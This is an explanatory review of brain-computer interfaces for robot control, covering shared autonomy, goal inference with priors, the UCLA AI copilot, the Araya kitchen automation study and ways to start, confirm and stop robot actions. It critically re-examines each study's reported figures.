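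The model got 90% of its output tokens right, which is less impressive than it sounds. Each command consists of three tokens, for forward or backward movement, turning, and height, and each token can be negative, neutral or positive. "Forward" is positive, neutral, neutral. If all seven commands are equally common, a model that always output "neutral" would get 71% of tokens right without using the EEG. If each wrong command contains one or two wrong tokens, getting 90% of tokens right means getting between 70% and 85% of whole commands right. Plashchinsky also trained the full model only for the four of the dataset's nine people whose signals the EEG network had classified best, and tested it on recordings with no live user.

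Although there are 840 assignments, the user can choose among only four commands at any moment, and someone has to write the text that determines which four. If she can't speak or type, a carer or another piece of software has to write it. She also has to remember which assignment is in use, because a thought that moved the drone forward a minute ago may now make it climb.

Gaze can supply the context without any text. *User Evaluation of a Shared Robot Control System* describes a headset that opens a menu above an object after the user looks at it for two seconds. The menu contains only the actions that the software classifies as possible for that object in its current state. *EEG-Driven AR-Robot System for Zero-Touch Grasping Manipulation* (2025) also combines motor imagery with augmented reality, which overlays labels on the user's view of the room. The paper lists predefined, inflexible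 targets among the main weaknesses of earlier systems.

A more recent interface replaces the planned movements with a vision-language-action model, a network that learns from demonstrations to turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. In *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Dossa and colleagues, 2026), the user looks at an object for three seconds, and the labels "Place" and "Use" appear on either side of it. She imagines pushing with her left arm for "Place" or pulling with her right hand for "Use". After the decoder makes the same prediction three times in a row, the software prepares the command for the robot. The action depends on the object, so "Use" makes the robot bring a mug to her face but open a drawer.

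Eighteen healthy people used the system to drink from a mug, put a spoon in a drawer and put a plate in an oven. The robot failed twice in 146 attempts at the separate steps. A full task took about two minutes, much faster than with NOIR, although the tasks were different. The decoder was 70% accurate on calibration data and 86% accurate in live use, where it could combine several predictions and users could override a wrong one with their eyes.

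These results are mostly evidence that gaze and the robot's software work well. The brain signal contributes one choice between two options. An error-free choice would provide 1 bit of information, but one with 70% accuracy provides only 0.12 bits. The researchers acknowledge that eye tracking alone could have handled all the input. They argue that using two kinds of signal spreads the effort, but they didn't compare the system with a gaze-only version.

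The word "generalist" also needs some qualification. The team trained the robot on 410 demonstrations of nine tasks and tested it on eight of them. The underlying model may be able to do much more, but the study doesn't show that it can act on a request that nobody demonstrated. Because the interface has only two verbs, the demonstrations determine what each means. For example, the trainers decided how close to the face the mug should stop. A user who wants the mug on the table beside her, or the drawer open only a little, can't tell the robot that.

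Having only two options also affects how users correct mistakes. If the user looks away before the decoder chooses an action, the software deselects the object and she can choose again. If she looks away afterwards, the software sends the other command. This corrects a wrong choice between "Place" and "Use". But if she selected the wrong object or no longer wants either action, looking away then only replaces one unwanted action with another.

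### Reading the goal once from the cortex

All of these systems reduce the brain signal to a label such as "mug" or "left hand" before the robot acts. *NI-ACT* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a robot does better if it receives a richer signal straight from the cortex. The study used a simulated robot arm and existing recordings from monkeys that had reached towards targets.

The system uses one network to convert about a second of neural activity into a summary of 128 numbers. A second network combines this summary with images from two cameras and the positions of the arm's joints. It plans about half a second of movement at a time, using new camera images for each plan. The summary stays the same for the whole attempt, so the brain signal determines which object to pick up and the second network controls the reach.

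For each simulated scene, the software picked a recording in which a monkey had reached in the direction of the target cube. The monkeys never saw the robot. Every scene contained three cubes, placed in three of seven possible directions. Each layout appeared three times in training, with a different cube as the target each time, so the arm had only a one-in-three chance of choosing correctly from the images alone.

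The researchers then left each of 30 scenes unchanged but replaced the neural recording with one for a different direction. The robot no longer picked up the original target in any scene. In 14 scenes, the new direction contained no cube, so the robot could not succeed. In the other 16, it picked up the cube in the new direction 13 times and picked up nothing three times. This is strong evidence that the neural signal, rather than something in the images, determined the choice.

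The team compared three versions of the signal in 132 new scenes.

| What the second network receives | Cubes picked up |
|---|---|
| One of seven direction labels | 91 (68.9%) |
| The direction as two numbers | 86 (65.2%) |
| The full summary of 128 numbers | 107 (81.1%) |

A further test suggests that the full summary outperforms the labels because of its format, not because it conveys more of what the monkey intended. The researchers replaced each summary with the average summary for the decoded direction, which removes everything specific to that attempt. On the 102 scenes where they tried this, the robot picked up 81.4% of the cubes, compared with 78.4% for the full summary and 68.6% for the labels. An ordinary seven-way decoder could therefore provide the same benefit by looking up a stored set of 128 numbers for each direction. The goal is still only one of seven directions and doesn't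 include how to grip the object or what to do with it.

The source of the signal seemed to matter more. The premotor cortex, just in front of the primary motor cortex, helps to prepare movements. In one monkey's recordings, barriers or distractors often forced the hand to set off in a different direction from the target, so the goal can be separated from the movement. The robot picked up 77.3% of the cubes using premotor signals and 53.0% using primary motor signals from the same time window. Most implants for controlling robots record from the primary motor cortex, so this difference could matter when surgeons decide where to place electrodes in people who would rather choose goals than steer.

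The comparison between premotor and motor signals rests on one session with one animal, and Li and colleagues trained each version of the robot's network only once. Two networks trained on identical data can differ by chance, and the reported significance tests account for differences between scenes but not between training runs. In the 114 scenes where both brain areas gave the correct direction, the robot still picked up 91 cubes with premotor signals and 63 with motor signals. Some of that gap could come from signal quality and some from chance differences in training.

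In a second monkey, the researchers used only signals from the half second before the cue to move. The robot headed for the correct cube in 29 of 30 scenes and picked it up in 20. Someone who can't move at all might therefore be able to convey a goal just by preparing to reach. But the monkey produced these signals while it was still waiting for the cue. A person can prepare an action and then decide against it, so a robot that acted on preparation alone would sometimes carry out plans that its user had dropped.

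No person or animal has used NI-ACT live. The results show that reading a goal once can be enough for a robot to act on, but not that it is better than continuous steering, because the researchers didn't compare the two.

Testing with a live user would also expose the main weakness of reading the goal only once, which is that the user can't change it during an attempt. An attempt can last about 23 seconds. If the user notices after five seconds that the red cup is empty and wants the blue one, the robot will keep reaching for the red one. In the same situation, the man in the UCSF study could have redirected the arm with his next imagined movement.

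Reading the goal again at every half-second planning step would let the robot follow a change of mind, but it would also create more chances to misread the goal. The premotor decoder was 97.2% accurate on recordings it hadn't been trained on. If each new reading were equally accurate and errors were independent, there would be a 70% chance of at least one wrong goal during a 23-second attempt. The software could wait for several readings to agree before switching goals, as the Freiburg decoder does before issuing a command, but the arm would keep moving towards the wrong cup for longer after a real change of mind.

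## Dividing control between the person and the robot's AI

If a robot reads the user's goal only once, it can't respond when the user changes their mind, but steering an arm through the whole movement takes more accuracy than most EEG decoders have. Shared autonomy is a compromise in which the user makes some of the decisions and the robot's software makes the rest. *Context-Based Filtering for Assisted Brain-Actuated Wheelchair Driving* (Vanacker, Millán and colleagues, 2007) described a wheelchair whose software estimated a steering command from EEG and adjusted it to suit the surroundings before sending it to the motors. Two healthy people drove it on their first day of training, and the results suggested that the adjustment could improve their driving considerably. Newer systems also guess which object the user wants, so a wrong guess can send the robot to the wrong place.

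### Blending the user's command with the robot's

In blending, the software computes the movement that it would make by itself and mixes it with the movement that the user commands:

u = (1 − α) × u_user + α × u_robot

The share α runs from 0, where the user has full control, to 1, where the robot does. Suppose the user steers right towards a red cup at 5 cm a second, while the software has selected a blue cup to the left and generates a command to move that way at 5 cm a second. With α at 0.3, the arm moves right at 2 cm a second. With α at 0.8, it moves left at 3 cm a second, even though the user is steering right at the maximum speed the controls allow.

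Besides blending, the review *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that hand over all control at set points in a task, and systems in which the user positions the hand while the robot controls its angle and grip. In a blended system, designers can fix α in advance or let the software change it, for example when an obstacle is near or when the software's estimate of the goal becomes more certain.

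Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, based α on confidence. Their 18 participants used a joystick instead of a brain signal, which makes it easier to see what the blending itself does. A camera on the robot's wrist finds the objects, and the software gives each one a score:

confidence = 0.3 × agreement + 0.7 × e^(−distance)

Agreement is 1 if the user steers straight at the object and −1 if they steer directly away from it. The share α rises with the highest score, up to 0.8.

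If the software measures distance in metres, nearness matters little on a tabletop, even though the weights seem to favour the nearest object heavily. A cup 5 cm from the gripper gets a lead of only 0.12 over one 25 cm away, while steering towards the farther cup and away from the nearer one gives the farther cup a lead of 0.6. A joystick user can therefore redirect the arm easily, but a brain-signal decoder that is wrong one time in four could redirect it just as easily by mistake.

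These users could not set the share of control directly, but they could let the robot take over by releasing the joystick. The arm then kept moving towards the object the software had chosen, at up to 4 cm a second. That is convenient for someone with a working hand, but when a BCI decoder detects no command, it may have missed "stop", or the user may be thinking about something else. The arm should then slow down, as Neuralink's wheelchair does.

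Farhadi and colleagues describe three ways to adjust the robot's share of control during use: the user asks for a change, the software responds to the demands of the task, or the software infers that the user is tired. Only the first leaves the decision to the user. However, it takes up one of the user's commands, which is a real drawback for someone who has only four, and a decoding error could change the robot's share without the user noticing.

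### Inferring the goal from signal and context

Before the software can help, it has to estimate the goal. Bayesian inference does this with the rule that let a language model turn "quills" into "pills", except that the prior now covers goals instead of words:

P(goal | signal, context) ∝ P(signal | goal) × P(goal | context)

The context might be the time of day, the objects in view or what the user asked for yesterday.

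Suppose a robot's records show that its user drinks from the blue cup nine times as often as from the red one, so the system starts with odds of 9 to 1 for blue. Her decoder identifies the cup she means 75% of the time, so a "red" signal is three times as likely if she wants red as if she wants blue, and each "red" multiplies the odds for red by 3.

| "Red" signals in a row | Odds, blue to red | More likely cup |
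|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 1 | Blue, 90% |
| 1 | 9 to 3 | Blue, 75% |
| 2 | 9 to 9 | Neither |
| 3 | 9 to 27 | Red, 75% |

After one request for the red cup, there is still a 75% chance that the user wants the blue one, and it takes three consistent signals to reverse the odds. A robot that fetched the more likely cup after a single signal would bring the blue cup whichever one the user requested.

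The software's arithmetic is correct. When this decoder outputs "red" once, she wants the blue cup three times out of four, because wrong readings on the usual days when she wants blue outnumber right readings on the unusual days when she wants red. The prior saves a lot of effort on average, but it distributes the benefits and errors very unevenly. Suppose the robot keeps collecting signals until the odds reach 27 to 1 for one of the cups, or 96.4% confidence. If errors are independent, the results are as follows.

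| Starting odds | Cup she wants | Robot brings the right cup | Average number of signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | Either | 96.4% | 5.6 |
| 9 to 1 for blue | Blue | 99.7% | 2.0 |
| 9 to 1 for blue | Red | 66.8% | 6.0 |

Across all requests, the robot with the 9 to 1 prior is right 96.4% of the time and needs fewer than half as many signals. But when she wants the red cup, she needs to send three times as many signals as when she wants the blue one, and she still gets the wrong cup a third of the time. A developer who checked only average speed and accuracy would miss this problem.

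The example also generously assumes that the signals are independent and the prior is correct. Successive EEG outputs are seldom independent, so three "red" outputs may provide little more evidence than one. If the robot learns its odds from the cups it has delivered, its own errors will distort those odds. She wants blue 90% of the time but gets it 93% of the time, so the next estimate of the odds would be about 13 to 1. A prior taken from other people's habits could be much further off.

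### The UCLA cursor copilot

The best-known test of an AI copilot with a brain signal is the UCLA study published in September 2025. An earlier version, *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024), describes the method in detail. Four people completed the study, three of them healthy and one a man who could not move his legs because of a chest-level spinal cord injury. An injury at that level leaves the arms working, so he didn't need the device.

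The decoder combines a neural network with a Kalman filter. The network, a version of EEGNet, processes the last second of EEG, and the team trained it with the task that makes eye movements useless. The filter turns the network's internal features into a cursor velocity 20 times a second. Only the filter adapts, because retraining the network on noisy live data could easily make it worse. Adapting the filter is enough to remove the steady pull in one direction that drift produces. The researchers still retrained the paralysed man's network on two of his five days. They left out another day because strong phantom pain prevented them from training a good decoder.

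He moved the cursor left by trying to move his left leg, right by trying to move his right leg, and up by trying to move both. Keeping still moved it down, so the decoder had no output for leaving the cursor in place. If he stopped to think, the cursor would tend to sink.

The cursor copilot is a second network, which receives the cursor's position and decoded velocity but not the identity of the target. There are nine places where the target can be, eight in a ring and one in the centre. The copilot gives each place a charge between 0 and 1 according to how likely it seems, and each charge attracts the cursor more strongly as the cursor gets closer. The software then adds the two velocities:

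v = 0.6 × v_decoded + 0.3 × v_copilot

Although the weights never change, the copilot's influence grows as the cursor approaches a charged target, because halving the distance roughly doubles the target's pull. The weights therefore don't give the user two-thirds of the control.

Training a copilot on real users would have taken too long, so the team trained it by reinforcement learning with a simulated one. The simulated user steered towards a target, took 0.3 to 0.6 seconds to change direction, and often veered off course while turning. The copilot earned a reward whenever the cursor got closer to the right target and a penalty whenever it moved away. Over 1.2 million steps, it learned to infer the target from the cursor's path. The simulated user always aimed for one of the nine targets, so the copilot never trained with someone who wanted to stop halfway or point at an empty part of the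 screen.

In the live test, participants had to hold the cursor on a target 2.3 cm wide for half a second. According to Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*, the copilot raised the paralysed man's target hit rate 3.9-fold. The preprint gives 4.33, and the study's dataset record, *Data* (2025), gave 4.3 in April 2025, so the figure fell slightly before publication. The preprint reports a 2.26-fold gain for the healthy participants.

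Most of the gain came from helping participants stop on the target. The copilot didn't significantly shorten the time they took to first reach a target, but it cut the median time they then spent drifting off and coming back from 4.74 seconds to 0.05. The person still did most of the choosing and the software did the fine positioning, which seems a sensible division. The gain therefore depends on how small the targets are. With larger targets and no copilot, the paralysed man had already hit a median of 88%, so there was much less to improve.

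Lee and colleagues point out that the copilot inferred the goal correctly on every successful trial, but this is true almost by definition, since a trial succeeded only if the cursor ended up on the right target. A better measure would be how often the copilot pulled the cursor towards a wrong target.

### An arm that grasps by itself

The robot arm used a different copilot, which did not blend its commands with the participant's. Participants steered the gripper over a table at up to 5 cm a second, while software set its height. A camera above the table located small blocks and coloured crosses. The copilot picked up a block when the gripper came within 2.54 cm of it, and put the block down when the gripper came within the same distance of a cross.

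Without the copilot, participants had to keep the gripper within a 6 cm radius for four seconds, and it then closed at its average position. In the main comparison, they had to move a named block to a named cross, with four blocks and four crosses on the table. A trial failed if the participant picked up the wrong block, chose the wrong cross or ran out of time. The supplement to *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* gives the counts.

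| Participant | Successes without copilot | Successes with copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed man | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 (31%) |
| Healthy, H1 | 10 of 32 (31%) | 25 of 32 (78%) |
| Healthy, H2 | 3 of 16 (19%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Healthy, H4 | 12 of 32 (38%) | 30 of 32 (94%) |

The copilot helped everyone. With its help, the paralysed man succeeded in 10 of 32 trials, too many to be luck. An arm that moved at random and grasped whatever it met would pick both the right block and the right cross one time in 16, or in about two of the 32 trials. But he still failed more than two-thirds of the time.

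The copilot also changed two things at once, because it spared participants the four-second hover and aimed the gripper precisely at the block, which is only 2.9 cm wide. The zero in the first row may show mainly that he couldn't hold the arm steady enough to grasp anything. The researchers could have separated the two effects by keeping the hover but letting the software aim the gripper.

The 93% success that Lee and colleagues report for the same man comes from a second task, which helps explain why it looks inconsistent with these counts. In that task, he had to move four blocks to four randomly placed crosses in a set order. He did this seven times, always with the copilot. The 93% is the share of blocks that were in the right place at the end, after any corrections (26 of 28). The supplement's caption describes it as a percentage of sequences, but no whole number out of seven comes to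 93%.

The two results are compatible. He succeeded 31% of the time when a single mistake ended the trial, but when he could put a wrong block back and try again, nearly all the blocks ended up in the right place. Moving objects around on a table at home is more like the second condition, while pouring tea is more like the first because it can't be undone. The corrections also took time. His median for a sequence was 392 seconds, or 49 seconds for each of the eight picks and places it required, compared with 136 seconds per sequence for the healthy participants.

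UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that the participant could not complete the arm task without AI. The supplement lists no four-block trials without the copilot, so this claim probably rests on his 32 failures with single blocks. The inference is reasonable, because someone who can't place one block is unlikely to place four.

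In its final form, the arm copilot inferred very little, although the same announcement says the AI inferred users' intent to position the blocks. The copilot did not estimate which block the user was likely to want and grasped the one within reach. Under this rule, an unusual choice takes no more effort than a common one, which is a real advantage over a system with a strong prior about what the user wants.

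Its weakness is that the user can't pass over a block without picking it up. An earlier rule, used in four of the paralysed man's seven sequences, was meant to address this by also taking into account the direction he was steering. With that rule, the arm once skipped the correct block and picked up a wrong one, and it twice failed to put a block down on a cross he had reached. The simpler rule avoids such errors only if objects are far enough apart, and in a home there would be no researcher to space them out. In the single-block task, the blocks stood 12 to 14 cm apart. In the four-block task, the researchers moved any block that landed within about 5 cm of another block or cross, just enough to keep the grasping zones from overlapping.

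Two other details make the results look better than a new user should expect. The team excluded trials in which the gripper dropped a block or failed to release it because of poor calibration. It also tested two more people with paralysed legs for a single day but did not continue with them, because their EEG didn't show clear enough differences between the leg movements. The researchers acknowledge that other mental tasks might have worked for these two. A third paralysed volunteer controlled the cursor but left for personal reasons. The copilot needs a usable signal to start from, and only two of the four paralysed candidates are known to have produced one.

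Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer at Miguel Hernández University, called the study a preliminary proof of concept in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025). He noted that it had a single patient and that the tasks were not meant to resemble daily life. He also wrote that the copilot helps without taking control away from the user. That may be right for the arm, but the study didn't test this claim. The researchers assigned every goal at random from a list the software already had, so a user never wanted something that the copilot rated as unlikely.

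### Three automation levels in a simulated kitchen

*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (2026), a study from the Tokyo company Araya, compared automation levels directly. Thirty healthy people worked in pairs in a simulated kitchen with two mobile robots. Each person had ten minutes to get an assigned meal (pasta or soup) and drink (beer or wine). A wrong item on the table counted as a failure for the pair.

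At the lowest level, users drove the robot by looking at zones on the screen. They selected an object by looking at it for up to three seconds, then chose "pick" or "place" by imagining a movement on the left or right. At the middle level, they looked at a landmark such as the cupboard and the robot drove there itself, but they selected objects and actions as before. At the highest level, they used imagined movements to choose a drink and a meal from pairs of pictures, and the robot did everything else.

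| Measure | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that succeeded | 2 of 15 (13%) | 12 of 15 (80%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |
| Pairs that ran out of time | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Average time for the task | 483 seconds | 425 seconds | 151 seconds |
| Average time spent giving commands | 250 seconds | 143 seconds | 17 seconds |

The lowest level of automation had a significantly lower success rate than both higher levels, and each step up in automation significantly reduced the time taken. The lowest level did worse partly because the robots had learned to grasp from demonstrations that began at fixed positions, and users who drove by gaze sometimes nudged the base out of place.

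Several of the other differences are less certain than the study's abstract suggests. The abstract describes the middle level as more reliable than the highest, but the gap is only two pairs out of 15 and is not statistically significant. Participants reported a significantly lower workload at the highest level than at either of the others, but the lowest and middle levels did not differ significantly. They also found the system significantly easier to use at each higher level.

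The results for sense of agency, the feeling of being the one who caused an action, are weaker still. Automation level had a barely significant overall effect on participants' feeling of being in control (p = 0.046), but no two levels differed significantly. The comparison closest to significance favored the middle level over the highest (p = 0.065). Automation level had no significant effect on feelings of helplessness. The paper's introduction says the lowest level was significantly worse for sense of agency, but the paper's own comparisons do not support this.

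The levels differed in more than automation. At the two lower levels, users selected objects by gaze and could clench their jaw to correct a wrong EEG choice. At the highest level, they selected meals and drinks by EEG alone. If a grasp failed, the robot made users repeat their commands at the lowest level, retried once at the middle level, and kept retrying at the highest. Comparing the middle and highest levels therefore compares eye tracking with EEG at least as much as it compares two amounts of automation. The researchers accept this and suggest the gap might have changed if users at the highest level had also selected by gaze.

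In tests on recorded data, the EEG decoder told left from right with 59% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers blame this low accuracy for the five failures at the highest level, all of which must have involved a wrong item because no pair ran out of time. But that explanation doesn't fit the results well. A pair had to get four choices right, and at 59% accuracy only 12% of pairs would do that. The software waited for three identical outputs in a row, which would raise accuracy to about 71% if errors were independent, but even then only a quarter of pairs would succeed, and two-thirds did. Live choices were probably much more accurate than the tests on recorded data suggest, so the study is a poor guide to how full automation would work with a decoder that is right 59% of the time.

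The most useful lesson is that designers can choose a high automation level and still let the user's most reliable signal decide the goal. At the middle level, an error in EEG, the noisiest signal, meant "place" instead of "pick" for an object the user had already selected by gaze, and the software ignored impossible commands, such as placing pasta that the robot wasn't holding. At the highest level, the same error put soup in front of someone who wanted pasta.

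Participants generally preferred the highest level of robot autonomy for routine tasks, although they wanted more feedback and a way to intervene. They were healthy people fetching assigned meals in a simulation, so errors did not affect what they ate. Someone who depends on the robot for every meal may care more about control, or may care less because of fatigue.

### Keeping unusual requests possible

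Developers could reduce the damage from wrong guesses by having the robot ask the person which goal she wants. It would do better to ask whenever the signal and the prior favor different goals than to ask only when two goals are nearly tied. The second rule fails the woman with the two cups because, after her first signal for the red cup, the system still gives the blue one a 75% probability and so may not treat the goal as ambiguous. Under the first rule, with her decoder and habits, the robot would ask in 30% of requests, and in three-quarters of those she would have wanted the blue cup anyway. Only a trial could show whether she would put up with so many unnecessary questions.

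The user's answer also has to come through a signal. If she replies through the same decoder, a question adds no more information than another repetition of her request. A more reliable signal adds more. The jaw-clench detector in the Araya study was 96% accurate on test data. At that accuracy, one answer indicating the red cup multiplies the odds for that cup by 24, which is enough to turn 9 to 1 odds for the blue cup into a 73% probability for the red one. One good signal is therefore about as informative as three poor ones, provided that the user can still clench her jaw.

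Capping the AI's share of control protects the user only if the cap is low enough. Belsare and colleagues capped this share, α, at 0.8 so that the user would always have some control. But if the user and the AI push in opposite directions at the same speed, the user can stop the arm only when α is 0.5 or less. If the decoder reverses the user's direction one time in four, her average command has only half its full strength, and the cap would have to be one-third. The confidence formula also gives some protection because it lowers the AI's share when the user resists, though by less when the decoder misreads the resistance.

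Designers can cap a prior in the same way. If the system never started with odds above 3 to 1, the woman would get the red cup 89% of the times she wanted it, instead of 67%, but an ordinary request for the blue cup would take an average of 3.9 signals instead of 2.0. The extra signals seem worthwhile when a wrong choice is a nuisance to undo, but may be too many for someone who tires after a few minutes.

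Showing the inferred goal before the arm moves, for instance by highlighting the blue cup on the screen, would let the user catch a wrong guess early. Farhadi and colleagues argue that users get frustrated with and lose trust in systems that are opaque or often override them, but they don't test a display in their review. A display helps only if the arm waits long enough for the user to object and the user has a reliable way to do so. In a system that selects objects by gaze, the highlight could make things worse, because it may draw the user's eyes to the wrong cup, which would look like confirmation.

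Testing on unlikely goals is the easiest of these measures and the only one that would show how serious the problem is. If a test copies daily life, only about ten in every 100 requests might be unusual, and a robot that gets a third of those wrong would still score about 96%. Researchers should therefore include many more unusual requests than occur in daily life and report accuracy on them separately. They should also include goals that the software doesn't know about. Belsare and colleagues did this with an older form of shared autonomy by giving it incomplete or wrong lists of the objects that users might want. The older method hindered and frustrated users in those conditions, although it had worked well with a correct list. Belsare and colleagues' own system, which finds objects by camera, required less time and effort in the same conditions, and most participants preferred it. Even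 a camera system that found every object would miss goals that aren't objects, such as keeping the arm where it is.

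## Starting, confirming, cancelling and stopping an action

Wanting the arm to stay where it is is also an intention, and the hardest one to decode. Imagining a left-hand movement produces a similar brain pattern each time, but rest covers many brain states, because a user at rest may be reading, chatting, worrying or dozing off. Most users want nothing from a robot for most of the day, so unintended activations add up.

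### When the user wants nothing

A decoder that works well by day can detect many unintended commands at night. Leinders, Aarnoutse and colleagues (2026), in *Implanted brain-computer interface functionality during nighttime in late-stage amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, studied a Dutch woman who clicked on a screen by trying to tap the fingers of her right hand. Electrodes on the surface of her brain picked up the attempts. The researchers ran her daytime decoder on 86 hours of recordings from 17 nights when she wasn't using the device. It would have produced 245 clicks an hour, and 13 times an hour it would have detected the longer signal that opened a window for calling a carer. The decoder was highly accurate by day in the same period, but her brain signals were stronger and more variable at night.

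The team then designed a signal that her sleeping brain was unlikely to produce by chance. She tried to move her hand during one four-second cycle of her ventilator, rested during the next, and repeated this about 11 times. Carers taped her eyes shut at night to protect them, so she followed the ventilator's rhythm instead of a visual cue. Carers logged 337 nights with this system. It made a false call on 8% of them and missed at least one real call on 15%. When the researchers reduced the required cycles from 11 to 10, the system made two false calls the next night. They changed it back because she preferred occasional missed calls to false ones.

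Her signal took about a minute and a half, which is bearable for requesting medication when there is no other way to ask, but too slow to stop a robot arm.

A man with ALS made the opposite choice. In *A dexterous soft hand exoskeleton restores intentional grasping* (2026), Nassour, Berberich and colleagues built him a powered glove that closed his paralysed hand when forearm sensors detected activity in the only muscle of that hand he could still control. He wanted to feed himself, and told the team that the glove should help when he wanted to grasp "and not do nothing". The researchers therefore made the detector sensitive, and the glove sometimes closed while he was resting.

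A second, slower check reduced this problem. After each trigger, a neural network examined a longer stretch of the muscle signal and could stop a mistaken grasp within half a second. On recorded test data, the check raised the share of rest samples classified correctly from 94.6% to 99.6% without cancelling any grasp he had intended. Acting first and checking afterwards suits a soft glove, which can reopen, but it would be a bad way to control an action that can't be undone, such as pouring hot water from a kettle.

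### A readiness score and a three-state gate

Most decoders start an action when their confidence in a command passes a threshold. Sultan, Sangani and colleagues (2026) separated the decision to act from the choice of action in *NeuroCommitSSM*. They recorded 32 healthy adults, mostly in their twenties, doing five tasks, including picking up a clock and switching on a fan. Each person wore eight EEG electrodes, muscle sensors on one arm and eye-tracking glasses.

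The network processes the signal in two-second windows, each starting a quarter of a second after the previous one. For each window, it estimates whether the person is acting or resting and which task they are doing, and it outputs a readiness score between 0 and 1. It learns the score from how close each training window is to the start of the action.

Two rules turn the score into a decision. The dwell rule starts an action only after the score has stayed above an upper threshold for several windows in a row. The hysteresis rule then keeps the action going until the score falls below a lower threshold. With thresholds of 0.7 and 0.4 and a dwell of four windows, scores of 0.8, 0.9, 0.75 and 0.8 start the action after about a second, and a later dip to 0.6 doesn't interrupt it. If the third score were 0.6 instead, those four windows wouldn't start the action, because 0.6 is below the upper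 threshold.

The robot has three states, called HOLD, ASSIST and COMMIT. In the intermediate state, ASSIST, the software tries to make the action feasible. The robot moves to COMMIT only if the readiness signal persists, the camera has a steady view of the target, and the planner has found a collision-free path that the arm can follow. If one of these conditions fails during the movement, the robot slows down and returns to HOLD.

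The researchers report false commits per 1,000 windows of rest. A new window starts every quarter of a second, so an hour contains 14,400 windows, and one false commit per 1,000 windows equals 14.4 per hour of rest.

| System | Sensors in use | False commits per 1,000 rest windows | False commits per hour of rest | Trials with any commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroCommitSSM | EEG, muscle and gaze | 0.75 | 11 | 30% |
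| NeuroCommitSSM | EEG only | 0.29 | 4 | 18% |
| Network trained on EEG alone | EEG only | 25.71 | 370 | 80% |
| Network trained on all three sensors | EEG only | 99.95 | 1,439 | 85% |

The paper's abstract compares 0.29 with 99.95, which makes the improvement look larger than it is. The network in the last row was trained on three kinds of sensor, and the researchers then switched two of them off. The network trained on EEG alone is a fairer comparison, and it made about a quarter as many false commits as the one in the last row.

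NeuroCommitSSM also makes fewer false commits partly because it seldom commits. If a user tried to start 20 actions an hour, the version with all three sensors would respond to about six and start 11 more that the user didn't want. With EEG alone, it would respond to three or four and start about four unwanted ones. The other networks could also make fewer false commits if their thresholds were raised until they responded to only 18% of attempts. The researchers used the same method to extract commits from every network but didn't compare the networks at equal response rates.

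False commits could be more frequent during an hour of real idleness than these figures suggest, because the rest periods came from short laboratory trials and the software reset its commit filter at the start of each one. With one sensor missing, the complete network averages 0.5 false commits per 1,000 rest windows in the paper's main results, but 7.5 in a separate table that tests the effect of removing parts of the network. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which could come from different thresholds.

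The system would probably work less well for someone who is paralysed. The participants actually moved their arms, and muscle sensors alone distinguished action from rest with 94% accuracy, compared with 79% for EEG alone. EEG alone identified the correct task out of five only 35% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. With EEG alone, the system would therefore often start the wrong action even when it started at the right time.

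Tests with a real robot arm provide better evidence for the gate than for the brain signal. The team replayed 42 recorded trials from people whose data it had held back. When the readiness signal alone could start the arm, it produced five false starts and 17 successes. When the camera check alone could start the arm, it moved during rest in every trial, so a clear view of the cup cannot replace a signal from the user. The full gate produced one false start and 41 successes. That result is hard to reconcile with the readiness filter responding to only 30% of trials from other people. The people held back for this test may have had unusually clear signals.

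### What a confirmation costs

Requiring a second signal before the robot moves can remove most false starts. Suppose a decoder produces four false signals an hour at random moments, and the robot acts only if another signal follows within ten seconds. The chance of a second false signal in that time is about 1.1%, so unwanted movements would fall from four an hour to about one a day. In practice the gain would be smaller, because false signals tend to come in bursts. A coughing fit, for example, could easily trigger both signals.

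Confirmation also blocks some actions that the user wants. If a decoder recognises 77% of commands, it will recognise both the request and the confirmation on the first try only 59% of the time. Users of the Freiburg service robot had to confirm every action in a plan before the robot carried it out. Each command took about nine seconds, so confirming the four actions needed to serve a drink added at least 36 seconds, a modest delay in a task that took nine minutes. Confirming every action would make it impossible to steer an arm by hundreds of small movements.

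Some designers let the robot go ahead unless the user objects, instead of waiting for confirmation. This saves the user effort when the robot is usually right, but it makes a missed signal more dangerous. If the decoder misses 23% of signals, a robot that waits for confirmation fails to start 23% of the actions the user tried to approve, while a robot that goes ahead by default carries out 23% of the actions the user tried to reject. Going ahead by default makes sense for fetching a blanket, but pouring boiling water should need a confirmation.

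### Stopping through an unreliable channel

The Freiburg users could interrupt the robot at any time by selecting "back", but this command went through the same decoder as every other. If selecting it takes nine seconds, an arm moving at 5 cm a second travels 45 cm before it stops, or 90 cm if the decoder misses the first attempt and the second takes as long.

Stopping can be harder to detect than starting. In a game that tested the ALS patient's control of his glove, the software recognised 97.1% of his attempts to start a grasp but only 82.4% of his attempts to end one.

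*On Error-Related Potentials During Sensorimotor-Based Brain-Computer Interface* points out that EEG decoders can distinguish only a few mental tasks, so reserving one for an "undo" command leaves fewer for other commands. Adding a new task for "undo" instead lowers the accuracy of all of them, which creates more errors to undo.

Designers can avoid decoding "stop" by making the robot move only while the user keeps sending "go". The UCSF arm worked this way, slowing down whenever the man stopped imagining a movement. However, missed signals also stop the robot. If the software checks twice a second and recognises "go" 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, a ten-second movement has only a 36% chance of finishing without an interruption. Making the robot stop only after two misses in a row raises that chance to about 96%. The user can still stop the arm in about a second if the decoder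 doesn't mistake rest for "go". But holding one thought for ten seconds is tiring, and having to do so removes much of the benefit of a robot that works by itself.

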